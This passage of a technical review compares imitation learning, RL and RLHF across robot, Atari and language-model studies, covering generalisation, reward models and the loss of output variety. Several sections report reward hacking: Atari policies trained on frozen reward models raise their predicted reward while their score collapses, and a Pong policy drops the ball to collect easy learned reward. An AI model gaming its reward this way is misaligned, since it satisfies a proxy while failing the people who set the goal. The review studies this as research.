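Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the comparison and found that training on only 2,000 demonstrations, and stopping early, gave a better SFT policy than the published one, which was trained on 16,000. RL still led by 82% to 46% when the movement had to change and by 75% to 60% when the objects and instructions changed, but by only 76% to 74% on visual changes.

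They also tried combining the methods. When PPO started from the SFT policy, it succeeded on 51% of the movement tests after a million steps, compared with 67% for PPO without that extra SFT stage. The resulting policy had kept some of the narrowness of the demonstrations. PPO did much better when it started from the original model and was penalised for departing from the SFT policy, with the penalty fading to zero by step 300,000. After a million steps, this version succeeded on 79% of the movement tests and matched the overall average that ordinary PPO needed two million steps to reach. Most configurations had two training runs and some only one, so small differences are uncertain.

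Practice doesn't always widen what a policy can do. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) reports using PPO to train another VLA, π0.5, in the LIBERO simulator after imitation. The reward, again given rather than inferred, was for success on the training instructions and scenes. After PPO, the standard model scored within 4 points of its starting score on every altered test labelled "Swap" or "Task". If a memorised movement already succeeds in the training scenes, replacing it with a rule that works elsewhere wouldn't increase the reward. Changing the training data did raise these scores, and the gains persisted after RL, though RL reduced some of them. Liu and colleagues varied the objects, tables and positions during practice, which may be why their policy generalised better.

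### From the simulator to the robot

Simulators make these comparisons possible because they can repeat a test hundreds of times under the same conditions, reset the scene automatically, and check exactly whether the object is on the plate. But real friction, lighting and object behaviour differ from the simulated versions, and a policy can learn to depend on the simulator's errors.

In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 to pick and place objects in a simulator with widely varied table and background textures, then ran it on a real arm without further training. It succeeded 10.9% of the time. A policy that also learned from 20 to 50 real demonstrations of each task, and kept imitating them while it practised in simulation, succeeded 81.3% of the time.

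Across four real tasks, that combined method averaged 66% success, compared with 46% for SFT on real and simulated demonstrations and 27% for SFT on the real ones alone. With OpenVLA, the averages were 64%, 40% and 9%. On picking and placing, the combined method's success rate also fell the least when Shi and colleagues introduced new kinds of object or new starting poses. They tested one trained policy per condition, with only 20 attempts at each drawer task, so the averages are more informative than the results for individual tasks. Practice in simulation improved performance on real robots, but training also needed real demonstrations to keep the policy from drifting.

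*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, applies the practice to real robots. It describes a model that folds laundry, makes espresso and assembles boxes. People label each attempt a success or a failure. The reward is −1 for every step, with a large extra penalty for failure, so it favours speed as well as success. A second network learns to predict the remaining reward from each moment, and its predictions are used to identify actions that went better than expected. The policy then trains by imitation on all the recorded data, with a label marking which actions were good. Human corrections are always labelled good. At run time, the policy receives the "good" label.

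This is closer to RLHF than the simulator studies are, because the reward depends on human judgement. But people judge every attempt directly, so the method doesn't need a reward model to predict their judgements. After practice on the robots, the final model had more than twice as many successes per hour on varied laundry and espresso tasks as it had before, and roughly half the failures.

The robot needed little practice compared with GAIL. To stop it folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down, the team collected two rounds of 600 attempts each, and the policy then succeeded 97% of the time. Each attempt was limited to 200 seconds, so the practice took at most about 67 robot-hours. PPO was the best algorithm in Liu and colleagues' simulator, but it did much worse than the company's method when both learned from the same recorded attempts at folding laundry. A ranking of algorithms made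 in a simulator, where fresh rollouts are easy to collect, may therefore not hold on a real robot.

The company also reports that its robot folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours, but its comparisons measured only speed and reliability on tasks the model had trained for, not whether practice helps with new kinds of task. People also had to reset the scene between attempts and, for some tasks, take over when the robot went wrong, so each attempt took human time that a simulator would have saved.

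## Video-game experiments: preferences with and without demonstrations

In most of the robot experiments, the reward came from demonstrations or from the simulator. Christiano and colleagues tested whether people's comparisons could supply it instead, on simulated robots and Atari games. A year later, in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues added demonstrations and compared the combination with each source on its own. Atari games suit this kind of test because researchers can hide the game's score during training and use it afterwards to measure how well the policy plays.

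### Comparisons alone

Christiano and colleagues' policies began by acting at random. While a policy practised, a program picked pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy's play and showed them to a person. The person chose the better clip, called a tie, or said that the two couldn't be compared. The team trained a reward model on these answers, and the model supplied the reward for further practice. To make sure the policy learned only from people, the team blacked out the score on the screen and gave no signal when a life or a game ended.

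Most of the judges were contractors who were given one or two sentences describing each task. They took three to five seconds to judge each pair, so each experiment needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons per task produced policies nearly as good as those trained on the true reward. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, in which a program always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, the policies did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to success. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except on a four-legged robot called Ant, where they were better. The contractors had instructions to prefer clips in which Ant stood upright, which helped.

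The seven Atari games were harder. Policies trained on 5,500 human comparisons improved substantially on most of them but often fell short of policies trained on the score. On Q\*bert, the policy never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On the racing game Enduro, the policy trained on human comparisons did better than the one trained on the score. Random steering hardly ever overtakes another car, so an untrained policy can learn almost nothing from the score, but people preferred clips in which the car got closer to overtaking.

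The method used far more practice than human judgement. In the Atari tests, people compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, which total 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the 50 million steps of practice. At 15 steps a second, that practice is about 926 hours of play. Christiano and colleagues estimated that computing for one run cost about $25 and five hours of labelling cost $36, so the two costs were similar.

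Their best-known result is a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. Without any demonstrations, the robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the policy practised for about 70 simulated hours, and that a reward the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant flip. Comparisons can also set a goal that differs from the game's own. In Enduro, where the score rewards overtaking, a policy learned from about 1,300 comparisons to drive level with the other cars. The researchers made the comparisons for these new behaviours themselves, so the tests don't show how well an outsider could teach them.

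### When the comparisons stop early

Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. In one version, all the comparisons came from the beginning of training. The reward model then captured only part of the true reward, and some policies behaved strangely. In Pong, a policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so the same rally went on indefinitely.

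This is covariate shift again, but in the reward model. Early clips show a beginner's play, and a reward model trained on them has to score the play of a much better policy. Further comparisons correct the reward in the states the policy now reaches, much as DAgger's labels correct a policy trained by imitation.

Other changes had less consistent effects. On the robot tasks, people would have had to compare many more single frames than clips to get the same result. Training the reward model to predict comparisons also worked much better on those tasks than training it to predict numerical scores. On the Atari games, neither method was reliably better.

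### What demonstrations could add

One weakness Ibarz and colleagues saw in learning from comparisons alone is that people can only compare behaviour the policy already produces. If the policy never finds the first key in Montezuma's Revenge, most pairs of clips contain no points, so the comparison is a tie.

Comparisons also carry little information, by their estimate only a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time. Leaving ties aside, a choice between two clips carries at most one bit, and they assumed 750 choices an hour. A person giving a demonstration picks one of 18 joystick actions 15 times a second, so the upper limit is about 225,000 bits an hour. Much of that is predictable from the previous action or irrelevant to the task, but the difference is still large. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) make the same argument for robots in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating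 Human Demonstrations and Preferences*. Their method uses demonstrations to narrow down the possible rewards before collecting any comparisons.

Ibarz and colleagues used demonstrations mainly to train the policy. In the full version, training went as follows.

1. The policy learned to imitate an expert game tester.
2. It played the game, and an annotator compared 500 pairs of clips from its play.
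3. The reward model trained on those comparisons. The policy then trained on the demonstrations again, this time with rewards from the model.
4. The policy practised for 50 million steps. The annotator compared another 6,300 pairs along the way, at a falling rate, and the reward model kept training.

The learning algorithm came from *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017). A network estimates how much future reward each joystick action will bring, and the policy nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate. In situations from the demonstrations, an extra loss pushes the estimate for the tester's action above all the others by a fixed margin. This loss still applies during practice, so the policy keeps imitating the tester. Developers of language models, by contrast, usually stop using the demonstrations once RL begins.

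The experiment covered nine games and compared four kinds of training:

- imitation only;
- preferences only;
- demonstrations and preferences;
- demonstrations and preferences with automatic labels, in which a program paired clips of the policy's early play with clips of the tester's and marked the tester's as better.

Every version that used preferences ran with 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 comparisons. Most of these comparisons were simulated from the game's score. The demonstrations ranged from about 12 minutes of play for Breakout to 84 minutes for Q\*bert, while a person would need about nine hours to make 6,800 comparisons.

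### Results game by game

The table gives average scores. Methods that used comparisons had 6,800 simulated ones. The imitation scores and those in the last column come from Hester and colleagues' runs on the same demonstrations. The policy in the last column also trained on the game's real score.

| Game | Tester's best | Imitation only | Preferences only | Both, with automatic labels | Demonstrations and real score |
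|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 34,900 | 576 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Private Eye | 74,456 | 43,048 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Hero | 99,320 | 5,903 | not given | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Q\*bert | 99,450 | 5,134 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Beamrider | 19,844 | 366 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 79 | 3.5 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Pong | 0 | −20 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
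| Seaquest | 101,120 | 196 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |
| Enduro | 803 | 135 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |

The method combining demonstrations and preferences beat imitation in seven of the nine games with about 1,000 comparisons. With more comparisons, it did so in every game except Private Eye.

Imitation was a weak baseline, doing worse than the tester in all 42 games in Hester and colleagues' tests. Overfitting to the small number of demonstrations, which the common view would predict, can't be the whole reason, because in most games the network couldn't perfectly reproduce the tester's actions even on its training demonstrations. Hester and colleagues suggest that the tester may have used information that the network didn't receive.

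Demonstrations helped most in games where points are hard to find. Without them, policies made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, and extra comparisons brought no benefit in Hero. In Q\*bert, a policy trained with demonstrations and the fewest comparisons beat one trained with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. Using only a fifth of the demonstrations, typically one play of the game, raised performance significantly, and using half did about as well as using the full set.

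Some of this advantage may depend on the learning algorithm. Christiano and colleagues used a different algorithm, which scored about 13,000 on Q\*bert with 5,500 comparisons and no demonstrations, close to the combined method's 14,000. On Beamrider it scored 10,000, more than twice the combined method's score. But on Enduro it scored zero with simulated comparisons, while Ibarz and colleagues' preferences-only policy reached 1,600.

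Ibarz and colleagues counted the result as better than human only in Pong and Enduro. The human baseline was one tester, whose best result in Pong was a draw. The combined method's score of 85 on Breakout was also slightly above the tester's best, but its scores in that game varied widely between runs, depending on whether the policy learned to tunnel through the wall of bricks and let the ball bounce around behind it.

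### When one source spoils the other

Adding preferences to demonstrations made performance much worse in Private Eye, a detective game. Points are rare in the game, so most comparisons were ties and the reward model had little to learn from. Imitation is also hard to beat there, since even training on the real score did no better. Adding the automatic labels restored performance, probably because they gave the reward model examples of good play that the policy rarely produced by itself.

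In Enduro, the tester who gave the demonstrations drove relatively badly, and a policy that had to keep imitating the demonstrations scored lower than one trained on comparisons alone. Ibarz and colleagues tried fading out the imitation loss during practice, which raised the score in Enduro but lowered it in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the policy still needed the demonstrations. Poyarkov and colleagues' robot policy did well with a similar fading penalty, so the right schedule seems to depend on how good the demonstrations are and how easily the policy can find rewards without them.

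In Breakout, the automatic labels caused a related problem and lowered the score. The tester never tunnelled behind the wall, so labels that always marked the tester's play as better trained the reward model to favour a mediocre strategy.

In Seaquest, no version came near the tester's score. The player commands a submarine that has to surface for air, and the policies never learned to surface because the penalty for the end of a game was too small to outweigh the points from shooting for longer. Comparisons also taught the value of rescuing divers poorly, because they show which clip is better but not by how much. A clip that beats one worth 10 points gets the same label whether it is worth 11 points or 100.

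The combined method was also sensitive to details of its demonstrations, even though the policy practised against a learned reward. Ibarz and colleagues once accidentally covered the on-screen score in a slightly different place in the demonstrations than in the policy's own play. In the games that relied most on demonstrations, this mismatch cut the policy's score to zero. Adding noise and stronger regularisation to make the policy more robust only hurt performance.

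### Human time

Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance, counting time spent both playing and comparing. Ibarz and colleagues put results from all nine games on one scale, where 0 is the score of a random policy and 1 is the best score from any method. With demonstrations, automatic labels and 3,400 comparisons, the lowest score across the games was higher than the median score with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations.

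An hour of demonstrating may not cost the same as an hour of comparing, though. The demonstrator was an expert player, while the people who compared clips had no experience with reinforcement learning and only had to judge what they saw. The saving is also only in human time, since each policy still trained for 50 million steps.

### People and the simulated annotator

A simulated annotator prefers whatever raises the game's score, and the researchers then grade the policy by that same score. Most of the results therefore show how well the method works when the annotator's preferences exactly match the test measure.

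To see how much simulating the comparisons mattered, Ibarz and colleagues had contractors make them instead for the version that used both demonstrations and preferences. The results were similar in most games, better in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

One cause was that the contractors tried to teach good habits. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised dying, which the score doesn't, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the policy could sometimes get more learned reward by dropping the ball and taking an easy hit when play restarted. In the games that need exploration, they preferred clips in which the policy seemed to be heading somewhere promising. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the policy repeated the same fruitless behaviour.

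Simple mistakes also contributed. Between 5% and 10% of the human labels were wrong. When the researchers added errors at that rate to simulated labels, performance fell only a little in most games, but it fell sharply in Montezuma's Revenge.

Human judgement isn't always worse than a simulated annotator's, since it helped Christiano and colleagues' policies on Ant and Enduro. Standing upright in Ant and catching up with the next car in Enduro are steps towards the goal, but staying alive in Montezuma's Revenge is useful only if the player also explores.

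### Freezing the reward model

If a reward model has learned a game's objective, a new policy should be able to learn from it. Ibarz and colleagues tested this by freezing the reward model from the most successful run of each game and training a new policy on it from scratch. The new policy had a fully trained reward from its first step, while the original policy had started with a crude reward that improved during training.

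The new policy did not do significantly better in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Its predicted reward kept rising while its game score collapsed, a clear case of reward hacking.

The frozen reward models were mostly accurate on the play of the policies they had trained with. But a new policy plays differently and can find behaviour that the model overrates and no annotator has compared. The models matched the true reward better over 1,000 steps than over 25, so one weakness was that they sometimes gave the reward at slightly the wrong moment. A model that gives the reward just before the player picks up a key, for example, might give it again each time the player walks up to the key and turns back.

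Continued labelling closes such loopholes. When the policy exploits one, the behaviour appears in the clips that the annotator compares. The annotator marks it as worse, and the reward model learns to score it lower. Scores still dropped for a while in some runs, especially when the labels contained errors, but Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen.

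This weakens the idea that a learned reward is what carries over. In three of the nine games, it didn't carry over even to a new policy playing the same game. It also affects the cost of labelling, because the comparisons can't all be collected in advance. Developers of language models usually keep the reward model fixed during an RL stage, and they face the same problem, which they call overoptimisation.

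### Larger worlds and more recent systems

In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team combined demonstrations with preferences in a simulated 3D house, where a person asks the policy to move objects or answer questions. The policy first learned from recordings of two people playing together. People then watched recorded interactions and marked moments of progress or failure, and the team trained a reward model on these marks, treating each as a preference between two moments in the same recording.

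After RL on this reward, with imitation training continuing alongside it, the policy succeeded about 92% as often as people did. On a simple test of putting one object next to another, further imitation had stopped helping, while RL roughly doubled the success rate. The policy also beat imitation-only policies with more than twice as many parameters. But the team collected 5.1 million marks, over 900 times as many judgements as Christiano and colleagues used for an Atari game. The team's tasks were far more varied, so the two totals aren't directly equivalent. Still, a small number of comparisons may not be enough outside a single game.

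A narrow goal can require few comparisons. Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, trained a policy on 9,875 hours of human play in the console game Bleeding Edge. In one part of the game, players run to any of three launch pads. The policy reached a pad 56% of the time. After fine-tuning on 300 successful runs, it reached one 89% of the time and went to each of the three about equally often. Jelley and colleagues then used simulated comparisons to make it choose one particular pad. A reward model trained on about 100 comparisons ranked more than 90% of new pairs correctly.

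RL with these reward models steered the policy reliably to the left pad, but after a day of practice the policy still reached the right pad only about 40% of the time. The reward was equally easy to learn for both pads. However, the demonstrations had made the policy narrower as well as more competent. The fine-tuned policy almost never ran to the right pad when it started on the right-hand side, so RL had almost no successes there to reinforce. Jelley and colleagues solved this by having the policy imitate its own highest-scoring runs before RL.

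Mixing kinds of feedback does not guarantee a gain either. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated six kinds of feedback, including demonstrations, comparisons and numerical ratings, on ten robot and driving tasks. Other kinds often matched or beat comparisons. Averaging the reward models from all six matched the best single kind on one running robot, but was no better than the average kind on a walking robot. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises starting with cloning and refining with preferences because this requires several training stages. It adds that training a single reward on demonstrations and preferences at once may produce conflicting signals.

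All the Atari policies were trained and tested on the same game, so their scores don't measure how well they would play unfamiliar games. Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) tested this in *SIMA 2*. SIMA 2 is a version of Gemini fine-tuned mostly on recordings of people playing several 3D games. It could carry out tasks in games absent from that training, including a Viking survival game called ASKA. It therefore generalised to new games after training mainly by imitation, although Gemini's pretraining also contributed. The team then let it practise in a new environment while other Gemini models set the tasks and scored its attempts, and it learned new skills without human demonstrations of them.

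## Language-model experiments with human preferences

The game experiments mostly trained and tested a policy on the same game. Changing the task is easier with language models, because a researcher can train a policy to summarise one kind of text and then test it on another.

### From Reddit posts to news articles

In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, which came with short summaries by their writers. Contractors compared about 64,000 pairs of summaries using a list of criteria, and the team used their choices for RLHF. People preferred the resulting policy's summaries both to the writers' own and to those of much larger models trained by SFT alone.

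The team then had the same policies summarise news articles, although all the human data and RL had used Reddit posts. Labellers rated the summaries from 1 to 7. OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that, once the researchers controlled for length, the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries scored above the human-written reference summaries. The models had read news articles in pretraining, so only the task of summarising them was new.

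This was early evidence that preference training carries over to new text, but it didn't show which training stage was responsible. An SFT model trained on the same posts might have handled news just as well. Kirk and colleagues set out to measure the effect of each stage separately.

They reused the Reddit dataset, as Swamy and colleagues later did. Their appendix lists 92,858 comparisons for training the reward model, more than their main text gives, and 116,722 posts with summaries for SFT. By those figures, RLHF used about 80% more human-made items than SFT, rather than 50% more.

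### Three methods, five tests

Kirk and colleagues started from Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and compared SFT on the Reddit summaries, RLHF using PPO with a KL penalty of β = 0.05, and best-of-16 sampling from the SFT policy. They chose settings such as the learning rate using only familiar kinds of text, because developers rarely have examples of the unfamiliar inputs users will enter.

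They also tested instruction-following models that another group had released as AlpacaFarm. These started from the same LLaMA model. The demonstrations used to train them were answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, while people supplied the comparisons.

Each task had a test set of familiar inputs and at least one of new inputs. For summaries, the new inputs were news articles. For instructions, they came from AlpacaEval, which collects requests from several public datasets, and Sequential Instructions, whose requests have several linked steps, such as sorting five emotions into two categories and explaining the choice. GPT-4 compared each output with a reference answer, and a policy's score was the percentage of comparisons its outputs won.

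| Test | Ranking by score | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts (familiar) | Best-of-16, RLHF, SFT | |
| News articles | Best-of-16, RLHF, SFT | Similar for all three |
| AlpacaFarm instructions (familiar) | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | |
| AlpacaEval | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Similar for all three |
| Sequential Instructions | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Much smaller for RLHF than for SFT |

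RLHF scored higher than SFT on every test, familiar or new. On news articles and AlpacaEval, however, its score fell about as much as SFT's, so its lead there came mainly from its higher score on the familiar tests. RLHF's score fell clearly less than SFT's only on the multi-step instructions.

When GPT-4 chose directly between the outputs of two policies, without a reference answer, RLHF's win rate against SFT was about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than on the familiar instructions. Best-of-16's win rate against SFT rose by about as much. RLHF may therefore generalise slightly better than SFT, which the other measure did not show.

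Kirk and colleagues suggest that RLHF's advantage grows as the new task gets further from the training data, which would explain why RLHF models do so well with real users. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one hard test and one set of models. The reference answers in that test also came from text-davinci-003, the model SFT was trained to imitate, so a perfect imitation would win only half the comparisons. A policy trained on people's preferences can do better than text-davinci-003 and so win more than half.

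### What the reward model contributed

On held-out comparisons, the reward model agreed with people 75.8% of the time for Reddit posts and 71.6% for news. Part of that drop occurred because the news comparisons were harder to predict. Two annotators agreed with each other about 70% of the time on Reddit posts and 66% on news. If every pair were equally difficult, a single annotator would pick the better summary about 82% of the time on Reddit posts and 78% on news. A reward model that always picked the better summary would then also drop 3 or 4 points, so this one lost little of its ability to judge summaries.

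Best-of-16 supports this, because it beat SFT on news while sampling from the same policy. Its generalisation gap was the same as SFT's, and Kirk and colleagues infer that its whole drop came from the SFT policy producing worse candidates. If the reward model had also got worse, the gap should have been larger than SFT's.

Best-of-16, which samples 16 outputs and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, beat RLHF on summarisation, so RL training had no advantage over selection there. RLHF did better on instruction following, but the models used for the two tasks differed in too many ways to tell why the ranking changed.

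In these experiments the learned reward transferred to a new kind of text. It worked better than some of the frozen reward models in the Atari experiments, probably because choosing among 16 summaries gives much less opportunity to exploit the reward's errors than training an agent for millions of steps.

### How far to trust the judge

Kirk and colleagues checked GPT-4's judgements against people's on 25 inputs from each summarisation test set. The table gives the percentage of summaries that beat the reference.

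| Judge | Reddit, SFT | Reddit, RLHF | News, SFT | News, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 40 | 40 | 8 | 24 |
| People | 40 | 48 | 30 | 30 |

On news articles, GPT-4 preferred RLHF to SFT and people saw no difference. On Reddit posts it was the other way round. With 25 inputs, each percentage has a standard error of between 5 and 10 points, so the check can't overturn the main result, but it doesn't confirm RLHF's lead on news either.

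A larger check was more reassuring, because GPT-4 matched people's recorded preferences 71.7% of the time on Reddit posts and 65.5% on news, about as often as people matched each other. But a judge that is as accurate as a person on average can still favour one policy's style, and a small bias is enough to move a win rate by several points.

Length is the most likely source of such a bias. Kirk and colleagues note that RLHF models tend to write longer answers, but report no correction for this in the win rates. The problem is worst for the multi-step instructions, because an answer that covers every step is usually longer than one that misses some. A policy that writes more could score well there without being any better at interpreting the request. AlpacaEval has since added a win rate that controls for length.

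The models were also small. Kirk and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with OPT, an older model family from Meta, at five sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. They trained on shorter, more negative or relationship-related posts and tested on the rest. A separate reward model, trained on the full dataset, scored the summaries. At the largest size, best-of-N beat RLHF and RLHF beat SFT, on both familiar and new posts. The generalisation gap also shrank as the models grew, more clearly for RLHF than for SFT.

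Results from the smallest models mean little. At 125 and 350 million parameters, the reward models predicted people's choices no better than chance, so RL at those sizes optimised noise. The trend with size is therefore hard to interpret, because larger models had both a better policy and a useful reward.

### The loss of variety

RLHF also made the summaries more alike. Kirk and colleagues measured variety in three ways:

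- **Wording:** the number of different short word sequences in a set of outputs, adjusted for length.
- **Meaning:** how far apart the outputs lie when a network called Sentence-BERT turns each into a list of numbers representing its content.
- **Logic:** how often one output contradicts another rather than implying it, according to a network trained to recognise both.

"Your appointment is now on 10 March" and "The hospital has moved your visit to 10 March" are worded differently but mean almost the same thing. A summary that gives the date as 3 March contradicts both.

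They applied each measure to 16 summaries of the same post, averaged over 500 posts, and then to a set with one summary from each post. On the same post, the LLaMA RLHF policy had much less variety than the SFT policy in wording and meaning, and about as much in logic. Across posts, the differences were much smaller. The OPT results include exact figures, averaged over the three ways of splitting the posts:

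| Measure | 125M, SFT | 125M, RLHF | 6.7B, SFT | 6.7B, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same post: wording | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Same post: meaning | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Same post: logic | 0.26 | −1.08 | 0.06 | −1.54 |
| Across posts: wording | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Across posts: meaning | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Across posts: logic | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The largest RLHF policy wrote nearly the same summary of a post every time, but its summaries of different posts varied as much as SFT's. The repetition is harmless for a patient who wants one good summary of a letter, but it matters for stories, brainstorming and any method that samples many answers and picks one. Kirk and colleagues suggest that SFT may be the better choice for those uses.

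The smallest policy's outputs lost most of their variety, even though reward models of that size couldn't predict human preferences. Learning those preferences therefore can't be the whole cause of the drop in variety, and training against any fixed reward function seems to be enough to cause it.

The finding is less general than people often assume. Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in variety between the instruction-following models. This may be because the measures they used suit short outputs, and instruction-following answers are much longer.

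### Why a stronger KL penalty did not restore it

Kirk and colleagues tried KL penalty coefficients (β) from 0.01 to 1. Higher values gave less varied summaries of the same post, and generally worse ones, even though the penalty pulls the policy towards the SFT model, which is more varied. They do not explain this result.

The formula for the best policy implies the opposite, since a large enough β gives back the SFT policy. The problem is therefore more likely to come from how training optimised the objective than from the objective itself.

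One possibility follows from splitting the penalty in two, as *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) does:

−KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of log π₀(y | x) + entropy of π.

The first term rises when the policy writes answers that are likely under the SFT model, and the second rises when its answers are more varied. In the hospital example, the three summaries have SFT probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A policy that always writes the most likely one, the café summary, raises the first term from −1.03 to −0.69 but lowers the entropy from 1.03 to 0, so its penalty is 0.69. When both terms are calculated exactly, the loss of entropy outweighs the gain in the first term. But PPO estimates them from samples, and if it responds more strongly to the first term than to the second, a stronger penalty will push the policy towards the SFT model's most likely answers, which would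 reduce both variety and quality.

Kirk and colleagues' settings may have contributed. They rescaled the advantages in each batch to a standard size, so a larger β gave the noisy penalty a larger share of each update without shrinking the update. Nobody has tested either explanation on their models.

Another mechanism makes lost answers hard to recover. The penalty, or reverse KL, averages only over what the policy now writes. Suppose the policy cuts the probability of the full summary from 0.2 to 0.0001 and keeps the other two answers in the same proportion to each other. The reverse KL is only 0.22, while the forward KL, which averages over what the SFT model writes, is 1.34. The policy also now writes the full summary once in 10,000 attempts, so training can rarely reinforce it. *ARMOR* (2026) reports this asymmetry in its RL runs, where raising β shrank the reverse KL sharply and the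 forward KL much more slowly. This mechanism explains why missing answers stay missing, but not why a stronger penalty would remove more of them.

Evidence from newer models points in the opposite direction to Kirk and colleagues' 2023 result. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favour one side of questions about values. With a weaker penalty, the models got worse at arguing the other side when asked. The RLHF runs used multiple-choice questions, so the reward and the penalty could be calculated exactly instead of estimated from samples. The study did not measure variety in summaries, but its result fits the idea that estimation, rather than the penalty itself, caused Kirk and colleagues' result.

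### Concentration by design

Even perfect training with a weak penalty would lose variety. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the formula for the best policy and compare two answers to the same prompt:

π₁(y₁) / π₁(y₂) = [π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂)] × exp((r₁ − r₂) / β).

A difference in reward therefore changes the odds exponentially. Suppose 60% of people prefer summaries that list the medicines first and 40% prefer the date first. The Bradley–Terry model turns this into a reward difference of 0.41. If the SFT policy writes both equally often and β is 0.05, as in Kirk and colleagues' main runs, the best policy writes the majority's version about 3,300 times as often as the other. Training usually stops long before this point, but it moves the policy in that direction.

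When two answers have the same reward, the formula leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. If the SFT policy writes one good answer 100 times as often as another with the same reward, the best policy will too, whatever the value of β. Equal rewards are common when a program marks answers only as right or wrong. A good answer that was rare under the SFT policy therefore stays rare relative to equally rewarded common ones, and GX-Chen and colleagues find that penalising forward KL instead doesn't solve this problem.

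Whether the concentration is a fault depends on why people disagree. *Diverse Preference Learning* cites a widely used dataset of chat comparisons in which raters disagreed 37% of the time. A policy that follows the majority usefully averages out errors if the raters disagreed by mistake, but it ignores the minority's preferences if they wanted different things.

Other papers give different causes for the loss of diversity. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising average reward, an objective that gives no credit for spreading probability over several good outcomes, and treats the KL penalty as only offsetting this effect. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the network may be unable to represent the ideal policy. With a weak penalty, training then favours any reachable policy that gives more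 valid answers, even if it gives only a few different ones. For rewards that a program can check, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trace much of the loss to continued training on problems the model already solves. More than one of these causes may apply to the same training run.

### How much supervised fine-tuning contributes

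Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with SFT, so they could not detect any loss of variety caused by SFT. In theory, SFT should remove less variety than RLHF because, as Lambert explains, it minimises forward KL, which penalises a policy for leaving out anything in its training data. But this penalty only preserves variety that the data contain.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured output diversity at every stage of training Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released the weights and data from each stage. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, including the Reddit posts and news articles from the earlier studies. The Think version learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, and the Instruct version learned from a broader mix of sources. Both then went through DPO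 and RL with checkable rewards. A third group, RL-Zero, went straight from pretraining to RL. The table shows how much the variety of meaning in the outputs changed at each stage, as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety.

| Version | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

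SFT reduced variety more than any other stage in both models that went through it. Think lost most of its variety when it was trained to copy two teachers, so DPO had little left to remove. Instruct kept more of its variety through SFT than Think did, and lost more in DPO. How much variety a stage removes therefore depends partly on what came before it, and an experiment that starts measuring after SFT will always attribute the loss to preference training or RL.

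Differences in how the models were trained complicate the comparison. Instruct's SFT stage started from Think's SFT model, so its 38% is the loss that remained after retraining on broader data. RL had no KL penalty and used checkable rewards, so its small effect is weak evidence about RL on a learned reward. The RL-Zero models also improved less in quality on some tasks. Their stories beat the pretrained model's only about half the time, while Think's and Instruct's won more than 97% of comparisons.

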